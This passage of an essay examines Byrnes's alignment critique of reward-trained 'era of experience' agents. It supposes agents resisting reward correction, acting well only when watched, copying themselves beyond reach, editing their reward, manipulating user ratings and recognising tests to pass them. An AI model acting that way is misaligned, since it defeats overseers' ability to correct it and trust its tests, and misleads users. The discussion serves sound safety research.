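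The next premise is about correcting bad rewards, which designers of reinforcement learning systems already do by trial and error. They see an agent misbehave, change the reward or the environment, and train again. OpenAI did this when its Dota 2 heroes crowded into one lane. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a long time and then fail badly, because an agent that is good enough at planning will plan around attempts to correct it. It could behave well while people are watching and copy itself somewhere they can't reach.

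A small calculation shows when an agent would have a reason to resist. Suppose it earns 1 point per step under its present reward, and people will correct that reward after *T* steps. The corrected behaviour would be worth only *q* points per step by the old standard. Preventing the correction is then worth

γᵀ(1 − *q*)/(1 − γ)

If *T* = 100 and *q* = 0.2, which are invented values, an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 would give up only 0.0002 points to prevent the correction. With 0.99 it would give up 29 points, and with 0.999 about 724. The long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want from their agents therefore also gives those agents a reason to resist correction.

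The calculation assumes an agent that foresees the correction and judges the future by its current reward, and OpenAI Five did neither. Designers could also try to avoid the problem by making the user's feedback the agent's whole objective, which is one way Silver and Sutton interpret their own scheme. Such an agent would welcome a correction that made the user happier, but it would also benefit from anything else that raised the user's ratings, including manipulation.

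The obvious fix is to shorten the agent's horizon. Some of Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind have worked on a method called MONA that steers agents away from long strategies people don't understand. Byrnes thinks methods like this give up too much capability. That is a judgement about what people will want to build, and a lab that cared more about safety than performance could decide otherwise.

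One reader suggested that developers may have to stop agents from cheating before they can build anything extremely capable, because agents that cheat are less useful. Another expected the fixes to work in every case that developers test and then fail in more extreme ones. KataGo's defences, which new attackers kept beating, fit the second prediction better. But those attackers had to search for weaknesses on purpose, and it is unclear how often ordinary use would expose similar ones.

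### What an agent wants after training

Byrnes doesn't assume that a trained agent wants reward for its own sake. In the kind of system he has in mind, one part learns to predict how much reward a plan will bring, and the agent chooses plans by that prediction. The true reward arrives only after the agent has acted. He compares the agent to someone who has never taken a highly addictive drug and avoids it because they don't want to become an addict, even though the drug would be intensely rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant or blocks the effect of opioids, which amounts to changing their own reward.

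An agent trained to get a red button pressed may want the button pressed and have no interest in breaking open the wall to short-circuit the wire behind it. One critic argued that this is fragile, because a stupid agent would be satisfied by videos of the button and a slightly too clever one would short-circuit the wire, so designers would need to hit a narrow target in between. Byrnes answered that the agent can know all about wires and still not want to touch this one, just as a person can understand how a drug works without wanting it. If the agent ever did short-circuit the wire, though, it would learn to want to do it again.

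The drug example is a warning for designers because the person who refuses the drug is acting on a goal that their reward system did not specify, and programmers would find it hard to predict such goals in an agent. If the agent is steering a boat in a video game, they can correct mistakes after they happen. But if an agent's first mistake is to edit its reward or send a copy of itself elsewhere, feedback comes too late.

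The last part of the argument is that understanding people does not make an agent kind to them. An agent that watches a man queue for ice cream learns that he wanted ice cream and that queueing is how to get it, but nothing it learns makes it glad for him. Most people do feel glad for others and tend to adopt the habits of those they admire, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives that are part of the brain's reward function. Without such drives, he argues, a capable agent will treat people as a skilled hunter treats prey, understanding them well but caring about them only as far as it is useful.

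Language models avoid this because pretraining leads them to directly reproduce the behaviour they observe. Byrnes therefore treats the apparent kindness of today's models as some evidence of how they will behave, though with reservations. He would consider the same conduct much weaker evidence in an agent trained only by reward.

The experiments with game-playing agents mostly support him, since they tended to cooperate or help only while it benefited them. XLand's agents are a partial exception, because they were considerate to copies of themselves without any extra reward, but they tended to dominate weaker players. Consideration limited to equals would be little reassurance to people living alongside a superhuman agent, because they would be weaker than it.

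### Borrowing a reward function from the brain

Byrnes says that nobody, himself included, currently knows a suitable reward function, but he thinks one probably exists. Some people are both extremely capable and kind, and if the brain is a reinforcement learner, their reward functions must be compatible with both traits.

His own research tries to work out how human social drives work, so that designers could copy or adapt them. He suspects that these rewards depend on what a person is thinking as well as on what they do. For example, many people wouldn't enjoy being admired for a proof they had secretly been given, even though the applause would sound the same. An observer who knew nothing about the agent's thoughts could compute all the rewards that Silver and Sutton suggest. If a reward shrank when the agent knew its success was fake, the agent would have much less reason to deceive.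 To build such a reward, designers would have to read the relevant thoughts from the network, which researchers have so far managed only for simple things, such as the location of a piece of cheese.

Even a complete account of human drives would need changes before it was used in an agent. Byrnes notes that people differ in how much they want status, probably partly because their innate drives differ in strength, and that programmers could set these strengths deliberately. This control would be an advantage over raising a child. But we know from experience how people behave, and a mistake in an artificial version of their drives might go unnoticed until the agent was powerful.

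Byrnes makes a fairly modest request of Silver and Sutton. He wants them to write the proposed reward as pseudocode, describe what training would look like, and let other people search for ways it could go wrong. He regards this as a research problem in reinforcement learning that should interest anyone good at the subject. The investor Lightspeed's post on Ineffable instead stresses that the technology's course depends on who builds it. Careful builders are more likely to look for flaws. Byrnes accepts that Silver considers extinction from AI a serious risk, but objects that a programmer can't work out what to write from concern alone.

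### Watching how agents treat the weak

If an agent trains in a simulated world rather than the real one, researchers can watch what it does before it can harm anybody. They could put a strong agent among much weaker ones and see whether it helps, ignores or exploits them. People would be the weaker party if the agent became superhuman, so this test is closer to the situation that matters than a contest between equals.

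If an agent robs every weak neighbour it meets in such a test, its designers have good reason not to release it. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because an agent with no concern for weak agents would still treat them well if they were useful to trade with or able to gang up on it. A useful test has to let the agent gain from exploiting weak agents and leave them unable to retaliate.

That still leaves the agent that can recognise a test. Suppose there are three kinds of agent. One cares about weaker agents and passes each test 95% of the time. An opportunist passes only 10% of the time. A third kind has no concern for others but recognises tests, and also passes 95% of them. If researchers start with the beliefs in the first row, each test passed changes them as follows. (All these probabilities are invented, and the calculation treats each test as independent.)

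| Tests passed | Agent cares | Opportunist | Recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 10 | 82% | 0% | 18% |

Two tests almost rule out the opportunist. Further tests add very little because the other two kinds of agent behave alike, so confidence that the agent cares can never rise above 82%. To do better, researchers need tests the agent can't recognise or other evidence, such as readings of its internal activity. An agent trained from scratch in a closed world may not suspect that anything exists outside it, which would help at first. This advantage would shrink as the agent learned about people and computers, which it would have to do to be useful.

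A simulated world also differs from the real one in ways that nobody chose. Silver and Sutton say that the abilities of earlier game-playing agents did not carry over from closed simulations with precise rewards to open-ended reality. Dispositions have to transfer in the same way. An agent that is gentle with weak agents in its simulation has learned what they look like there, and it may not recognize a person on the other end of an email as one of them.

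Continual learning further weakens the inference. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* describes agents that keep learning for as long as they run. A test before release examines the agent only as it is then, and years of new rewards could erode any good values it showed. Researchers would have to keep repeating the tests after release, when the agent is no longer confined to a simulation.

### What evolution gave people

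EQT Ventures' *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* compares Ineffable's ambition to Darwin's theory and expresses hope for "a companion law for intelligence", meaning that a simple process might produce great ability. The comparison also bears on values. Evolution produced creatures that love their children and sometimes risk their lives for strangers, without any recordings of kind people to copy. So demonstrations can't be strictly necessary for concern about others.

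Human evolution also suggests that it may be hard to instil a particular goal. If we think of reproduction as evolution's objective, then evolution optimised for it over an immense period and still produced people who use contraception and mostly pursue other things, such as friendship, food and music. Designers who select agents by one standard might likewise get agents that care about something else.

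Whether that worry carries over depends on whether training corresponds to evolution or to a human life. Byrnes compares evolution to the programmer who writes a reward function, and a human life to the training run. Falling off cliffs killed our ancestors, so evolution built in a fear of heights, and each child learns from that fear to keep away from edges. On this reading, contraception shows that the reward was a poor substitute for reproductive success, just as the bonus for hitting targets was a poor substitute for finishing the boat race. A designer can write a reward with much more foresight than evolution had. But when people refuse addictive drugs, the mismatch arises during learning, between the reward and what the learner ends up wanting, and foresight about the reward alone doesn't remove it.

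One of Byrnes's critics argued that much of what people care about must come from evolution and culture rather than their own learning, because no creature can learn by trial and error to avoid a mistake that kills it the first time. If so, an agent will not come to care about the real world through its own rewards, and designers have to build that concern in or let the agent imitate somebody. Byrnes agrees that evolution supplied the drives, but he denies that imitation is a separate source of values, because he thinks people imitate others when they find it rewarding.

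Their dispute matters for an agent with no human data. Although evolution worked without examples, every modern person grows up with them, and children learn language, manners and most of their moral vocabulary from others. The social drives may be enough to make a child want to fit in, but other people may still have to show the child how. An agent with exactly the same drives, raised only among copies of itself, could care deeply about other agents without knowing what people regard as a promise.

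Human history is also mixed evidence about how kindness holds up when one side is much stronger. Byrnes himself notes that the Europeans who reached the Americas could have gained by trading peacefully, but many of them, despite having ordinary human social drives, found it more profitable to kill or enslave the people living there. In his more hopeful example, working adults could take everything from their pets and elderly parents, but most don't want to. Social drives seem to make people treat those they care about well, without determining how many others they care about.

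### Where experiments run out

Much of this argument is empirical. Researchers could build small versions of the two-level reward and see whether agents learn to manipulate the feedback, and at what level of planning ability they begin to resist correction. They could also test whether a reward modelled on social drives produces concern for others that lasts after the reward stops and extends to unfamiliar creatures. The hardest question is whether results from weak agents hold for strong ones, because Byrnes's argument implies that a flawed plan will look successful for a long time. Successful demonstrations would therefore do little to refute him, though a small agent that hid its behaviour to avoid correction would support his argument.

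Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew how to give an agent any values they liked. In a talk, Sutton objected to people worrying about AIs that don't exist yet, treating them as outsiders and assuming they will be terrible. He has denied that he hopes for human extinction. Part of his objection is a prediction that powerful AIs need not be hostile. Byrnes replies that one can reason about future algorithms before anyone builds them, as Sutton does in his own paper with Silver. The rest of the objection is about whether it is fair to regard such machines with suspicion from the start. Byrnes answers that people don't have to choose between fearing AIs and simply trusting them, because they can try to build AIs that care about human well-being for its own sake.

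Even that aim assumes a view of ethics. A critic pointed out that if there are moral truths that any good reasoner could discover, then an AI's ability to find them and its willingness to act on them matter more than the instincts it starts with. Byrnes thinks that people reach moral conclusions by combining reason with social instincts, so an AI with both could do at least as well. He would also consider a future without friendship or compassion bad, however well its inhabitants cooperated. The critic wanted a plan that would turn out well whichever view of ethics is right, and feared that a powerful AI could make a mistake permanent, whereas earlier generations could usually repair what their parents got wrong.

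In the scheme proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the user's satisfaction decides what the agent should pursue. This respects the user's wishes but doesn't account for anyone else. A landlord might be delighted with an agent that raised profits by frightening tenants into leaving, and the feedback would then reward the agent for doing more of it.
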